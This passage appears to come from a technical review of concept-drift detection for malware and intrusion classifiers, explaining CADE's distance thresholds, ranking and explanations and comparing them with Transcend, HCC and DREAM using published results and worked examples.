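Later systems divide such families into clusters. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) does this with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and sets isolated ones aside. The system accepts a new sample if its distance from the nearest cluster's centroid is no greater than that of the furthest training sample in that cluster. *FARM* (2026) uses the same kind of limit. If the five samples above formed one cluster, the limit would be 1.4, so a sample at 0.3 would pass and one at 1.6 would not. This limit depends only on the most distant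 sample that DBSCAN keeps, whereas the MAD is based on medians.

Yang, Lie and Papernot print a version of the formula that divides by b times the median distance instead of b times the median deviation from it. With that change, the sample at 1.6 in the worked example would score only 0.4. A sample at the centroid would score 0.67, so no sample could reach 3.5 by being too close. The threshold of 3.5 has its usual meaning only with the original denominator.

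### Ranking the flagged samples

CADE ranks the flagged samples by their distance to the nearest centroid rather than by their MAD score, starting with the furthest, so that analysts see the most novel samples first.

Suppose one flagged sample lies 2 units from the tight class in the worked example and has a score of 6.7. Another lies 8 units from a looser class with a median distance of 3 and a MAD of 1, so its score is 5. Ranking by MAD score would put the first sample at the top, mainly because its nearest class is very uniform. Ranking by distance puts the second at the top because it is further from anything in the training data. It also reduces the effect of the absolute value in the score. A sample flagged at a distance of 0.3 goes to the bottom of the list, even though its MAD score is higher than that of a sample at 1.6.

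Ranking by distance does not account for how much each class normally varies, so an unusual variant of a widely spread family can rank above a new family that lies just outside a tightly clustered one. Yang and colleagues found that variants of known families caused many of CADE's false alarms.

The ranking makes the exact threshold less important. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 3.5 to 2, F1 stayed at 0.96 on the Android data and fell from 0.96 to 0.94 on the network traffic. A lower threshold flags more samples, but most of the added samples rank low. The researchers evaluated CADE by simulating an analyst who works down the list from the top, so these scores mostly reflect the ranking.

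CADE also ranks all flagged samples in a single list. If one new family has 500 samples, they may fill the top and hide a smaller family further down. Yang and colleagues suggest clustering the flagged samples so that an analyst needs to inspect only a few from each group. *CADE-FIRCE* raises an alarm for a whole batch when the number or proportion of flagged samples exceeds a limit.

### Explaining a flagged sample

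An analyst can't tell from a distance of 8 what is new about an app, so the explanation module looks for a small set of features that account for most of the distance between the flagged sample and its nearest class. It replaces some of the sample's features with those of a reference sample and checks how far the result moves towards the centroid.

The reference is the training sample closest to the centroid of the nearest class. CADE needs a real sample because the centroid exists only in latent space and has no permissions or function calls to copy. Copying real values also works for categorical features, for which adding a little noise or averaging would be meaningless.

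Write x for the flagged sample, r for the reference and c for the centroid. A mask s contains a 1 for each feature to replace and a 0 for each feature to keep. The altered sample is

x̃ = x ⊙ (1 − s) + r ⊙ s

where ⊙ multiplies the lists feature by feature. CADE looks for the mask that minimises

E‖f(x̃) − c‖ + λ₁ · (‖s‖₁ + ‖s‖₂)

The first term is the latent distance that remains after the replacements. The second term penalises long explanations and equals λ₁(k + √k) for a mask with k ones. Yang and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.001. Before the search starts, a filter excludes every feature that has the same value in x and r, because replacing it would change nothing.

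Suppose an encoder outputs a single number. It adds 3 if an app can send text messages, 2 if it can lock the screen and 0.0005 if it can use the camera. The flagged app can do all three, the reference app can do none, and the centroid is at 0. Both apps can use the internet, so the filter excludes that feature.

| Features replaced | Remaining distance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0005 | 0 | 5.0005 |
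| Text messages | 2.0005 | 0.0020 | 2.0025 |
| Text messages, screen lock | 0.0005 | 0.0034 | 0.0039 |
| Text messages, screen lock, camera | 0 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |

The third row has the lowest total, so the explanation consists of the text-message and screen-lock features. Replacing the camera feature as well would bring the app exactly to the centroid, but the reduction in distance is smaller than the added penalty.

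With 1,340 features, there are far too many masks to try them all. CADE instead learns a probability pᵢ for each feature and treats sᵢ as a Bernoulli variable, a coin toss that gives 1 with probability pᵢ. Training by gradients requires knowing how a small change in pᵢ affects the result, but a coin toss jumps from 0 to 1 with nothing in between. The concrete distribution replaces it with a smooth approximation. In its standard form, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

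sᵢ = σ( [ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) + ln(u / (1 − u))] / T )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and T is a temperature. With pᵢ = 0.7 and T = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives 0.9998 and a draw of 0.2 gives 0.005. Most values are close to 0 or 1, and 70% of them are above one half, as with the original coin. But sᵢ now changes smoothly with pᵢ, so CADE can adjust all the probabilities at once by gradient descent. The features with high final probabilities form the explanation.

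On average, CADE selected about 45 of the more than 1,000 Android features and 16 of the 83 network features. In one example from Yang and colleagues' supplement, the flagged sample was network traffic from an intruder scanning for weaknesses, and the nearest known class was DoS-Hulk, an attack that floods a server with requests. Several of the 18 features CADE selected recorded shorter gaps between replies, which makes sense because a server flooded by DoS-Hulk responds slowly. Others recorded larger packets and a higher ratio of incoming to outgoing traffic. Another was the timestamp, which shows only that the two attacks happened at different times. Yang and colleagues consider it the only wrong selection. However, if replacing the timestamp brought the sample closer to the centroid, the detector's distance depended partly on the date, and the explanation correctly included it.

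### Why explain the distance and not the boundary

Most methods for explaining a classifier look for the features that would move a sample across a decision boundary. Yang and colleagues first tried this approach on drift. CADE's boundary comes from a threshold, so they had to train a small neural network to imitate it. Because they had few drifting samples to train on, they created more by adding random noise to the latent representations of those they had. They then searched for the features that would move a flagged sample across the imitated boundary.

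This worked poorly because the normal samples occupy a small region, and a drifting sample may be very far from it. Replacing a few features leaves the sample outside that region, where the imitated detector still classifies it as drifting with about the same confidence, so the search can't distinguish useful replacements from useless ones. Distance provides a signal at every step, because a replacement that moves the sample from 8 units away to 6 counts as progress even if the sample is still outside.

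In a test on one Android family, CADE's replacements reduced the average distance from 5.36 to 0.07, while the boundary method reduced it only to 3.96. This comparison favours CADE because its search minimises the same distance that the test measures. For the network attack, CADE reduced the average distance from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4% of the samples crossed the boundary. The features an analyst gets in that case explain much of the distance, but changing them would rarely make the traffic look normal to the detector.

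A simpler alternative is to select the features with the largest gradients of the latent distance. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this and found it about as bad as choosing features at random. They suspect this is because a gradient measures only the response to a tiny change, while a drifting sample needs a large one. Android features are either present or absent, so they cannot change by a tiny amount. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* describes later work that explains a drift score with integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the sample. This takes larger changes into account without searching for a mask.

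CADE's explanations have several limits. Each one describes how a sample differs from a single member of its nearest class, so a different reference member could produce a different list of features. The list can't include a feature that the encoder ignores. The altered sample also doesn't have to be a working program, because the module copies features independently of one another, whereas an adversarial sample must still run and do its harm. The search can also give different results on repeated runs. In the notes to their code, Yang and colleagues describe the Android explanation step as time-consuming and non-deterministic, and they supply the saved output for reproducing their results.

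### Computational cost

Most of the computation for detection happens during training, before any new samples arrive. It grows with the number of iterations and the number of model parameters. It also grows with the square of the batch size, because the contrastive loss compares samples in pairs. A batch of 32 contains 496 pairs, and a batch of 256 contains 32,640. Yang and colleagues used these two sizes for the Android and network data and consider the amount of computation acceptable.

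CADE scores new samples with relatively few distance calculations. With N classes, up to n training samples in each and K new samples, it computes about Nn distances once and then NK more. Transcend, an earlier drift monitor from 2017, compares each new sample with the training samples of every class, so its number of comparisons grows with NnK. For 10 classes of 1,000 samples and 10,000 new apps, CADE needs about 110,000 distances, while Transcend's formula gives 100 million comparisons. The measured difference in running time was much smaller, presumably because training the autoencoder accounted for much of CADE's time. On the network traffic, CADE took an average of 1,423 seconds and Transcend took 4,289.

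CADE took 3.2 seconds to explain one network sample. The boundary method took 3.7 seconds, plus 76.5 seconds to build its approximation of the detector. At CADE's speed, explaining 1,000 flagged samples would take about 53 minutes, so an operator could explain every alarm on a typical day's list.

### The assumption of clean labels

CADE assumes that the training set contains no mislabelled samples. Labels determine which pairs the contrastive loss pulls together, so one wrong label affects many pairs. If a banking trojan is labelled "SMS fraud", training pulls it towards the SMS fraud samples and pushes it away from other banking trojans. The mislabelled sample also shifts the SMS fraud centroid. The MAD can tolerate a minority of such samples, but CADE computes it only after training, when the wrong labels have already shaped the latent space.

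Malware labels are often unreliable. Yang and colleagues left a family named Opfake out of their Android experiments because antivirus programs disagreed about whether its samples belonged to FakeInstaller, a similar family. While looking for a dataset with more families, they found that one of the most common family labels in a public collection from 2018 was "high". Its 8,417 samples got that label because a program misread the phrase "Malicious (High Confidence)" in scan reports. Training CADE on that collection would pull thousands of possibly unrelated programs toward one cluster. CADE could then miss a new family whose samples landed among them.

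CADE needs labels from at least two classes, because its training pushes apart pairs of samples from different classes. An attacker who can add samples to the training data could exploit this dependence on labels. Yang and colleagues left both accidental and malicious labelling errors to future work.

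## How CADE performed on unseen malware families and network attacks

Yang and colleagues tested CADE mainly by leaving one labeled malware family or network attack out of the training data. They put all its samples in the test set and checked whether CADE ranked them above new samples from the known classes. They then repeated the test with a different class left out.

### The two test collections

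The Android samples came from Drebin, a collection of apps from 2010 to 2012. Yang and colleagues used 3,317 samples from eight families, the largest with 925 samples and the smallest with 132. In each of eight runs, they left out a different family, sorted the samples from the other seven by creation date, and trained on the oldest 80%. They tested on the newest 20% and all of the left-out family. A random split would have let CADE train on apps newer than some of its test samples, which isn't possible in deployment.

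The network data came from IDS2018, a collection of simulated attacks and ordinary traffic. Yang and colleagues took a tenth of the traffic in their chosen classes, which gave 130,702 flows (records of single connections). About half were normal. The rest came from DoS-Hulk (43,487 flows); SSH-Bruteforce, which guesses passwords (11,732); and Infiltration, in which an intruder enters through an email attachment and scans for further weaknesses (9,238). Each attack was the unseen class in one of three runs.

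In their supplement, Yang and colleagues report that a neural classifier without drift monitoring correctly labelled 99.8% of the Android samples and nearly all the network flows from known classes. When the test sets included the unseen class, its average accuracy fell to 62% on the Android samples and 56% on the network flows, because it had no correct label for the new samples.

For each monitor, Yang and colleagues reported the highest F1 that their simulated analyst reached at any point in the ranking. Finding that point exactly requires the true labels. A real analyst can stop when false alarms become frequent, but will usually score somewhat below the published F1.

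### Detection results

The table gives averages over the eight Android runs and the three network runs. Transcend is the 2017 drift monitor mentioned earlier. The last row, calculated from the class sizes alone, shows what a monitor would score if it flagged every sample.

| Monitor | Drebin precision | Drebin recall | Drebin F1 | IDS2018 precision | IDS2018 recall | IDS2018 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
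| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Transcend | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Flag everything | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

When the Iconosys family was left out of training, more than 97% of the first 150 samples on CADE's list were Iconosys, and they included nearly all of the family's 152 samples. With Transcend, an analyst had to inspect 350 samples, more than half of them irrelevant, to find most of the family. With the plain autoencoder, inspecting 600 samples uncovered only slightly more than 80% of the family.

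Unseen samples were far more common in these tests than they would usually be in practice, making up 17% to 66% of each Android test set. In the Iconosys run, at most four of CADE's first 150 samples were false alarms. The test set had 632 known samples, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.6%. If only one app in a hundred came from a new family, the same error rates would give a precision of about 60%.

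On Drebin, softmax confidence beat Transcend and came within 0.05 of CADE, although Yang and colleagues had argued that confidence is unlikely to reveal new classes. Their argument fits the network data better, where confidence and Transcend both had an average recall of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47. Two complete successes and one complete failure would produce those figures, so CADE's main advantage on the network traffic was that it did not fail completely on any of the three attacks.

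Like CADE, the plain autoencoder ranked samples by their latent distance to the nearest centroid. The comparison therefore shows that using labels greatly improves the latent space for detecting unseen families and attacks, but not how a monitor based on reconstruction error, such as MagNet's first detector, would have performed on the same data.

CADE could have recognised an unseen network attack partly by its timestamp, and only a run without that feature would measure the effect. The F1 of 0.96 on this traffic was also sensitive to the choice of λ and margin, but much less so to the amount of data. Using up to 30% of the traffic instead of 10% left F1 between 0.96 and 0.98.

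### Transcend and its p-values

Transcend converts a measure of how unusual a sample is into a p-value, the share of a class's known members that are at least as unusual as the sample. The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses such comparisons to attach guaranteed error rates to predictions.

Suppose the measure is the softmax probability of the class "banking trojan", where lower values are more unusual. Ten known trojans have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60.

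| New app's probability | Known trojans at least as unusual | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |

A p-value near zero means that hardly any known trojan fits the class as badly as the new app does, so the app is probably drifting. Transcend compares the p-value with a separate threshold for each class. But if the app in the last row belongs to a new family and the classifier misclassifies it as a trojan with high confidence, its p-value of 0.8 makes it look like an ordinary trojan.

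Transcend's original code handled only two classes. Yang and colleagues extended it by calculating a p-value for every known family and ranking each sample by its highest one, so a sample looked suspicious only if it fitted no family. They used the negative of the softmax probability to measure how unusual a sample was. This choice probably weakened Transcend, because a p-value can't recover information that the underlying measure lacks. Transcend also works with other measures, including distance to a class centroid. The experiment therefore shows that CADE's learned distance beat softmax-based p-values, but that distance might have worked just as well inside Transcend.

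### What Transcendent changed

In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) made Transcend practical for large collections and explained why it works. Conformal prediction assumes that new samples come from the same source as the old ones and belong to a known class. If even the predicted class has a low p-value, one of these assumptions has probably failed. Barbero and colleagues argue that Transcend succeeds because it treats this failure as a sign of drift.

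Its main practical problem was calibration. To find out how unusual each training sample was, Transcend removed that sample, retrained the classifier on all the others, and repeated this for every sample. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their system, Transcendent, offers three shortcuts:

| Calibration method | Processor time |
|---|---|
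| Remove a tenth of the samples at a time and pool the resulting p-values | 46 hours |
| Set aside one calibration set and train once on the rest | 11.5 hours |
| Train ten classifiers, each with its own calibration set, and take a majority vote | about 36 hours |

All three compare new samples with samples the classifier did not train on. CADE instead calculates its limits from its own training samples, which can make the limits too tight.

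Transcendent also finds its thresholds with less computation, using random search instead of the original Transcend's exhaustive grid search. In one test, 10,000 random trials reached the same F1 of 0.99 as a grid of 1.3 million combinations.

Barbero and colleagues trained a malware detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on each month from 2015 to 2018. Without a monitor, the detector's F1 over the four years averaged between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on the calibration split. Among the apps that their monitor, Transcendent, accepted, the average rose to 0.83 with pooled p-values, 0.76 with one calibration set and 0.95 with the majority vote. Accepting apps by the classifier's probabilities instead gave an average of 0.39 to 0.53.

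Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, and the rate rose each year. The detector's F1 on the rejected apps was between 0 and 0.06, which Barbero and colleagues take as evidence that the rejections were almost always justified. An F1 this low shows that the detector would have missed nearly all the rejected malware. But F1 ignores harmless apps that the detector labels correctly, so Transcendent may have rejected some of those unnecessarily.

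These experiments involved separating malware from harmless apps and did not include CADE, so they don't show which monitor is better at finding new families. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, a 2026 design for ranking suspicious Windows files, still uses conformal rejection to flag individual files for review.

### Variants of known families

CADE performed worse when FakeInstaller, the largest Android family, was the unseen one. By the time an analyst had found every FakeInstaller sample, precision had fallen to 82%. FakeInstaller made up two thirds of the test set, so flagging every sample would already have given 66% precision. With 925 unseen samples, 82% precision means CADE wrongly flagged about 203 of the 478 known samples, or 42%.

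Many of the false alarms came from two known families, GingerMaster and Plankton. Leaving out such a large family forced Yang and colleagues to split the remaining data at an early date, when few GingerMaster or Plankton samples had appeared, and later samples of both looked very different from those few. They count these detections as errors because the families were known, but point out that an analyst might still want to see how a family is changing.

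The same problem appeared in a larger test with Blue Hexagon, a security company where two of CADE's seven developers worked. Yang and colleagues used 20,613 Windows malware samples from 395 families, collected between August 2019 and February 2020. They trained CADE on the 5, 10 or 15 largest families in the data up to 10 January, each with at least 298 samples, then tested it on samples from the following month. The test samples also included Tinba and Smokeloader, two families that the company's analysts had seen evade machine-learning detectors.

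| Known families | Precision | Recall | F1 | New families detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

With 15 known families, CADE still beat Transcend, which scored 0.76. The decline in CADE's score comes almost entirely from lower recall. Yang and colleagues explain that the added known families included variants that had drifted even further from their centroids than the new families had. These variants rank high, and an analyst can avoid most of them by stopping early, which keeps precision high but misses a fifth of the new-family samples.

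The tests used at most 15 known families, although the database contained 395, because Yang and colleagues found no public collection with labels reliable enough for a larger test. The trend from 5 to 15 known families gives no reason to expect an F1 near 0.95 with hundreds.

### Retraining after in-class drift

Yang and colleagues tested in-class drift only briefly, and judged CADE by how much the samples it selected improved a classifier. They trained a support vector machine to separate Drebin's malware from harmless apps. They then removed Drebin's apps from Marvin, an overlapping collection that runs from 2010 to 2014, and tested the classifier on the rest. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 on the training data to 0.70 on Marvin's remaining apps.

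The researchers randomly split the remaining 18,771 Marvin apps in half. CADE and Transcend each selected the most suspicious apps from one half. The researchers added these to the Drebin training data with their correct labels, retrained the classifier, and tested it on the other half.

| Apps added | 0 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with CADE's selection | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
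| F1 with Transcend's selection | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

With CADE, 150 labels were enough to recover most of the lost performance. CADE took 1.2 hours, compared with 10 hours for Transcend. The paper reports Transcend's score with 150 labels as 0.74 in the text but 0.76 in the table.

The test was favourable in several ways. The split was random, so the added apps came from the same period as the test apps, whereas an operator has to label current apps to prepare for future ones. Adding 150 randomly chosen apps might also have helped considerably, but the test did not include that comparison. The test also used Drebin and Marvin in the same way as the original Transcend study, which Barbero and colleagues criticise because this makes drift unusually easy to detect. They measured the difference between training and test malware with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero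 for identical distributions. It was 697 for Drebin and Marvin but averaged 190 for their own data, where apps changed gradually over five years.

### How well the explanations worked

The explanation module tests described earlier used the Android family FakeDoc and the Infiltration attack as unseen classes. CADE's replacements cut the average distance to the nearest centroid by 98.8% for FakeDoc and 79.9% for Infiltration.

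The detector then accepted 97.64% of the altered FakeDoc samples but only 1.41% of the altered Infiltration samples, partly because the known network classes form tight clusters. In the supplement's plots, most normal flows lie within about 0.2 of a centroid, so the average altered Infiltration sample, at a distance of 2.3, is still far outside the clusters.

Other methods did worse when limited to the same number of features. Choosing features at random hardly changed the distance. COIN, an existing method that explains an outlier by separating it from its neighbours, reduced the distance for Infiltration by about a quarter but increased it for FakeDoc. None of the other methods moved any FakeDoc samples across the boundary.

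A small distance doesn't prove that the selected features mean anything to an analyst, so Yang and colleagues examined one randomly chosen FakeDoc app, whose nearest known family was GingerMaster. CADE selected 42 features, 27 of which were present in the app. Several were permissions to read, write, receive and send text messages, and another was the function that sends them. This matches outside reports on the two families, which describe FakeDoc as signing victims up for paid services by text message. Other permissions fit this purpose less directly, such as one that lets the app stop background processes, which could hide an incoming message, and one that lets it disable the screen lock. CADE also selected the address of an advertising service that FakeDoc commonly uses.

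The list also included less obvious features, such as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi permissions. An analyst who didn't already know how FakeDoc makes money would have to work out which of the 27 features mattered. The researchers themselves judged how well the features matched the outside reports, so the example shows that an explanation can be sensible, but not how often one would help an analyst with unfamiliar malware.

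Yang and colleagues also looked at Tinba, a banking trojan in the Blue Hexagon data. CADE placed it nearest a family called Wabot and selected 45 features. These included signs of UPX (a tool that compresses programs), a Windows library that Tinba uses to encrypt text, and a setting that lets a program use more than two gigabytes of memory. That setting is standard in 64-bit programs, but most Windows malware is 32-bit. The researchers suggest that this difference may partly explain why Tinba evaded other detectors.

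### Later tests by other researchers

Yang and colleagues released their code and the processed Drebin and IDS2018 data, so other researchers can repeat the main experiments. The closest rerun is in *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025), by a team at Queen's University Belfast. The team used the same eight Drebin families and the same kind of time-based split, but CADE's average F1 was 0.62 instead of 0.96. The team was testing a rival method that replaces CADE's pairs with triplets (a sample, another from its class and one from a different class) and uses clustering to set its limits.

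The table compares both systems with the F1 that a monitor would get by flagging everything.

| Unseen family | Unseen samples | Known samples | Flag everything | CADE | Belfast system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | 925 | 478 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| DroidKungFu | 667 | 529 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Plankton | 625 | 538 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GingerMaster | 339 | 595 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
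| BaseBridge | 330 | 597 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Iconosys | 152 | 632 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Kmin | 147 | 633 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| FakeDoc | 132 | 636 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

CADE's F1 scores are higher when the unseen family is larger, and in most rows they are only about 0.1 above what flagging every sample would score. This pattern would be expected if CADE caught nearly all the unseen samples but also flagged a large share of the known ones. For example, if it caught all 132 FakeDoc samples, an F1 of 0.38 implies about 430 false alarms among the 636 known samples.

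The paper doesn't explain the gap from the original result, but the two teams may have measured different things. Yang and colleagues reported the best F1 score at any cutoff in CADE's ranking. The Belfast team describes CADE as using its MAD threshold. If the team scored CADE's alarms at that fixed threshold, both results could be right, because CADE could rank new families near the top and still set its threshold far too low, as thresholds calculated from training samples tend to be. An operator would then get results closer to Yang and colleagues' by relying on the ranking, and closer to the Belfast team's by treating every flag as an alarm.

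The Belfast team's autoencoder averaged an F1 of 0.78 with a MAD threshold and 0.81 with clustering. Most of its advantage over CADE therefore came from the latent space or from details of how the team set CADE up, rather than from the choice of threshold.

The same team's later paper, *FARM* (2026), gives CADE's precision and recall separately. The researchers trained on eight Windows malware families and introduced eight others one at a time. CADE caught 96% of the unseen samples, but more than a third of its alarms were false, for an average F1 of 0.77. The Drebin rerun also suggests that CADE has high recall but many false alarms. FARM, which refines the earlier triplet system, had a precision and recall of 0.84 and an average F1 of 0.83. An operator who most wants to avoid missing new families might still prefer CADE, despite its lower F1.

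In *Ransomware-as-a-Service and Its Evolution*, Fachkha, Razaulla and colleagues ran a similar test on six ransomware families with a detector modelled partly on CADE. It learns without family labels, by comparing two slightly different encodings of the same program, and flags anything more than one standard deviation from the nearest centroid. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 89%. Results were worst for the two smallest families, with precision of 32% for Babuk and 35% for Sodinokibi. Fachkha and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of samples, but the detector never trains on the family left out, so a small family can't have weakened its training in that run. More likely, the same false alarm rate lowers precision much further when there are few unseen samples to find.

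In the *FARM* experiments, the system flagged at least 83% of the samples from seven of the unseen families but only 20% of those from Vobfus. Vobfus often installs two other kinds of malware, Fareit and Zbot, and both were in the training data. The researchers retrained the system without Fareit, then without Zbot, and each time Vobfus landed beside whichever of the two remained. It formed a separate cluster only when they removed both. CADE must have caught at least 69% of the Vobfus samples, because its recall averaged 96% over eight families. Its many false alarms suggest that a stricter threshold was part of the reason it did better.

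## HCC and DREAM: tying the drift detector to the classifier

CADE's autoencoder learns from the classifier's training data but never uses the classifier's predictions, so its alarms may not match the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the developers of a banking trojan rewrite most of its code but keep the few permissions the classifier relies on. CADE may flag the new version because it lies far from the old ones, even though the classifier still labels it correctly. If the developers change only those few permissions, the trojan may stay close to its family's centroid while the classifier starts labelling it harmless. This mismatch is one of the main objections to CADE in *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024).

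The separation also has advantages. An operator can run CADE beside a production classifier without changing the classifier, and can replace the classifier later without replacing CADE. A separate monitor doesn't inherit the classifier's weaknesses, such as its failure to separate dogs from cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

### HCC: one encoder for detection and classification

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) tested CADE on a realistic mix of mostly harmless apps. CADE's main Android tests had used only malware. They trained a CADE-style autoencoder on harmless apps and two malware families, and it mapped about half the samples of a third family, Admogo, in or near the region of harmless apps.

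They blame the contrastive loss, which treats two malware families as no more alike than malware and a harmless app. Their hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC) uses a loss with three levels of similarity. For a pair of samples at latent distance d, with a margin m, the cost is:

- d, if both belong to the same malware family
- max(0, d − m), if both are harmless or they come from different malware families
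- max(0, 2m − d), if one is malicious and the other harmless

HCC averages the loss over each of the three kinds of pairs and adds the averages. The table compares the loss for single pairs under the two systems, both with a margin of 10.

| Pair | Latent distance | Cost in CADE | Cost in HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same malware family | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Different malware families | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Different malware families | 15 | 0 | 5 |
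| Malicious and harmless | 12 | 0 | 8 |

CADE pushes malware families apart, while HCC keeps them close together and pushes harmless apps further away. HCC's encoder must therefore learn features that malware families share, which a new family may also have. In a plot by Chen and colleagues, samples from the Admogo family fell in the malware cluster even though the encoder had not been trained on that family.

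HCC has a small classifier instead of a decoder. The classifier takes the latent representation and outputs the probability that the app is malicious. Training adjusts the encoder and classifier together, adding the usual penalty for wrong labels to the contrastive loss. HCC may therefore label a new family correctly without detecting that it is new. This is fine for a system that only separates malware from harmless apps, but not for one that has to name the family.

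### The pseudo-loss

HCC also has to choose which new apps an analyst should label. The training loss measures how badly a labelled sample fits the model, but a new app has no label. HCC therefore computes the loss as if its own predicted label were correct. Chen and colleagues call the result a pseudo-loss.

The classification part of the pseudo-loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the predicted label, so it ranks apps in the same order as low softmax confidence does. For the contrastive part, HCC finds the new app's nearest neighbours in the training set, whose true labels are known. It averages max(0, d − m) over neighbours that have the predicted label and max(0, 2m − d) over the others, then adds the two averages. It leaves out the same-family term because HCC doesn't predict a family.

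Here is a toy example with a margin of 10 and three neighbours per app:

| New app | Predicted label | Neighbours | Contrastive pseudo-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to known malware | Malicious | Malicious at 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| Between the two groups | Malicious | Malicious at 6 and 12, harmless at 8 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Far from everything | Malicious | Malicious at 30, 32 and 34 | 22 |
| New family among harmless apps | Harmless | Harmless at 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |

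A new version of a known trojan gets a low score if it still lies among malware, so HCC doesn't use an analyst's time on drift that the classifier already handles. Chen and colleagues show this for two drifted samples of a known family, Fakeinst. A sample from an unknown family, Umpay, fell between the malicious and harmless clusters and got a high score. The last row of the toy example shows the drawback of sharing an encoder. If the encoder places a new family among harmless apps, the classifier mislabels it and the pseudo-loss doesn't flag it.

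### Choosing which apps to label each month

Chen and colleagues simulated years of use on two collections of Android apps, each about a tenth malicious. APIGraph contains about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018. The other contains about 100,000 apps from 2019 to 2021, which they sampled from the AndroZoo archive. They trained each system on the first year and tuned it on the next six months. In every later month, the system selected a fixed number of apps, received their labels, updated itself, and classified the following month's apps. The labels came from antivirus results collected later rather than from an analyst.

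Without updates, a classifier missed an average of 38% of the malware in the APIGraph test. The table shows the percentage missed with monthly updates. Two of the systems use a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler type of classifier. One selects apps by CADE's drift score, and the other selects the apps whose SVM predictions are least certain.

| Labels per month | APIGraph: SVM, CADE's selection | APIGraph: SVM, least certain | APIGraph: HCC | AndroZoo: SVM, CADE's selection | AndroZoo: SVM, least certain | AndroZoo: HCC |
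|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.1 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 62.0 | 48.8 | 27.7 |
| 100 | 23.5 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 58.8 | 43.1 | 27.4 |
| 200 | 21.7 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 51.3 | 40.3 | 27.7 |
| 400 | 20.6 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 21.5 |

False positive rates were below 1% in every case but one. With CADE's selection and 50 labels a month, the SVM flagged 12.9% of the harmless apps in APIGraph.

Comparing the two SVM systems gives the most direct evidence against CADE, because they differ mainly in how they select apps to label. Selecting apps by the classifier's uncertainty worked better at every labeling budget, and on APIGraph, 50 labels chosen that way gave better results than 400 chosen by CADE. CADE's selection had worked much better on the Marvin apps, but that test used a random split and unusually obvious drift. Neither experiment measures how well CADE finds new families, which is its main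 purpose.

An average APIGraph test month had about 380 malicious and 3,600 harmless apps. With 200 labels a month, HCC missed roughly 36 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones, while the SVM that selected its least certain apps for labeling missed 54 and wrongly flagged 31. HCC's performance was also steadier. The SVM missed more than 20% of the malware in nine months, mostly in 2014 and 2015. Chen and colleagues found that HCC recovered quickly because it selected samples from the family responsible for the most misses, which the SVM didn't do.

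The pseudo-loss accounts for only part of HCC's lead. HCC also uses a different classifier, and each month it continues training from its previous state, while the other systems retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues report that continued training can help considerably, probably because it gives the newest samples more influence. On the AndroZoo apps, HCC still missed more than a quarter of the malware with 200 labels a month, no improvement over its result with 50.

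### DREAM: comparing predictions before and after reconstruction

HCC requires replacing the existing classifier, which many operators won't want to do. DREAM, by He and colleagues, keeps the existing classifier while training a detector that uses the classifier's predictions. The detector is a contrastive autoencoder like CADE's, with two additions.

The first gives some latent units a fixed meaning. Each represents a malicious behaviour, such as stealing private data, controlling the phone remotely or demanding a ransom, and the experiments used ten of these behaviours. Training penalises a unit when its output doesn't match the label for its behaviour, and skips behaviours whose labels are missing. The remaining latent units have no assigned meaning and help to separate the classes.

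The other addition is the concept reliability loss. Write M(x) for the classifier's probabilities on an app and M(x̂) for its probabilities on the app's reconstruction. The loss is

R(x) = −Σₖ Mₖ(x) · ln Mₖ(x̂)

It is low when the classifier gives the same confident answer for both. Training changes only the autoencoder, which learns to keep whatever the classifier needs to reach its usual answer. For a new app, DREAM combines this loss with the classifier's uncertainty:

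drift score = −ln(maxₖ Mₖ(x)) + λ₃ · R(x)

The table shows the score for a classifier with two classes, with λ₃ set to 1.

| Probability of "harmless" for the app | Same for its reconstruction | Uncertainty | Reliability loss | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
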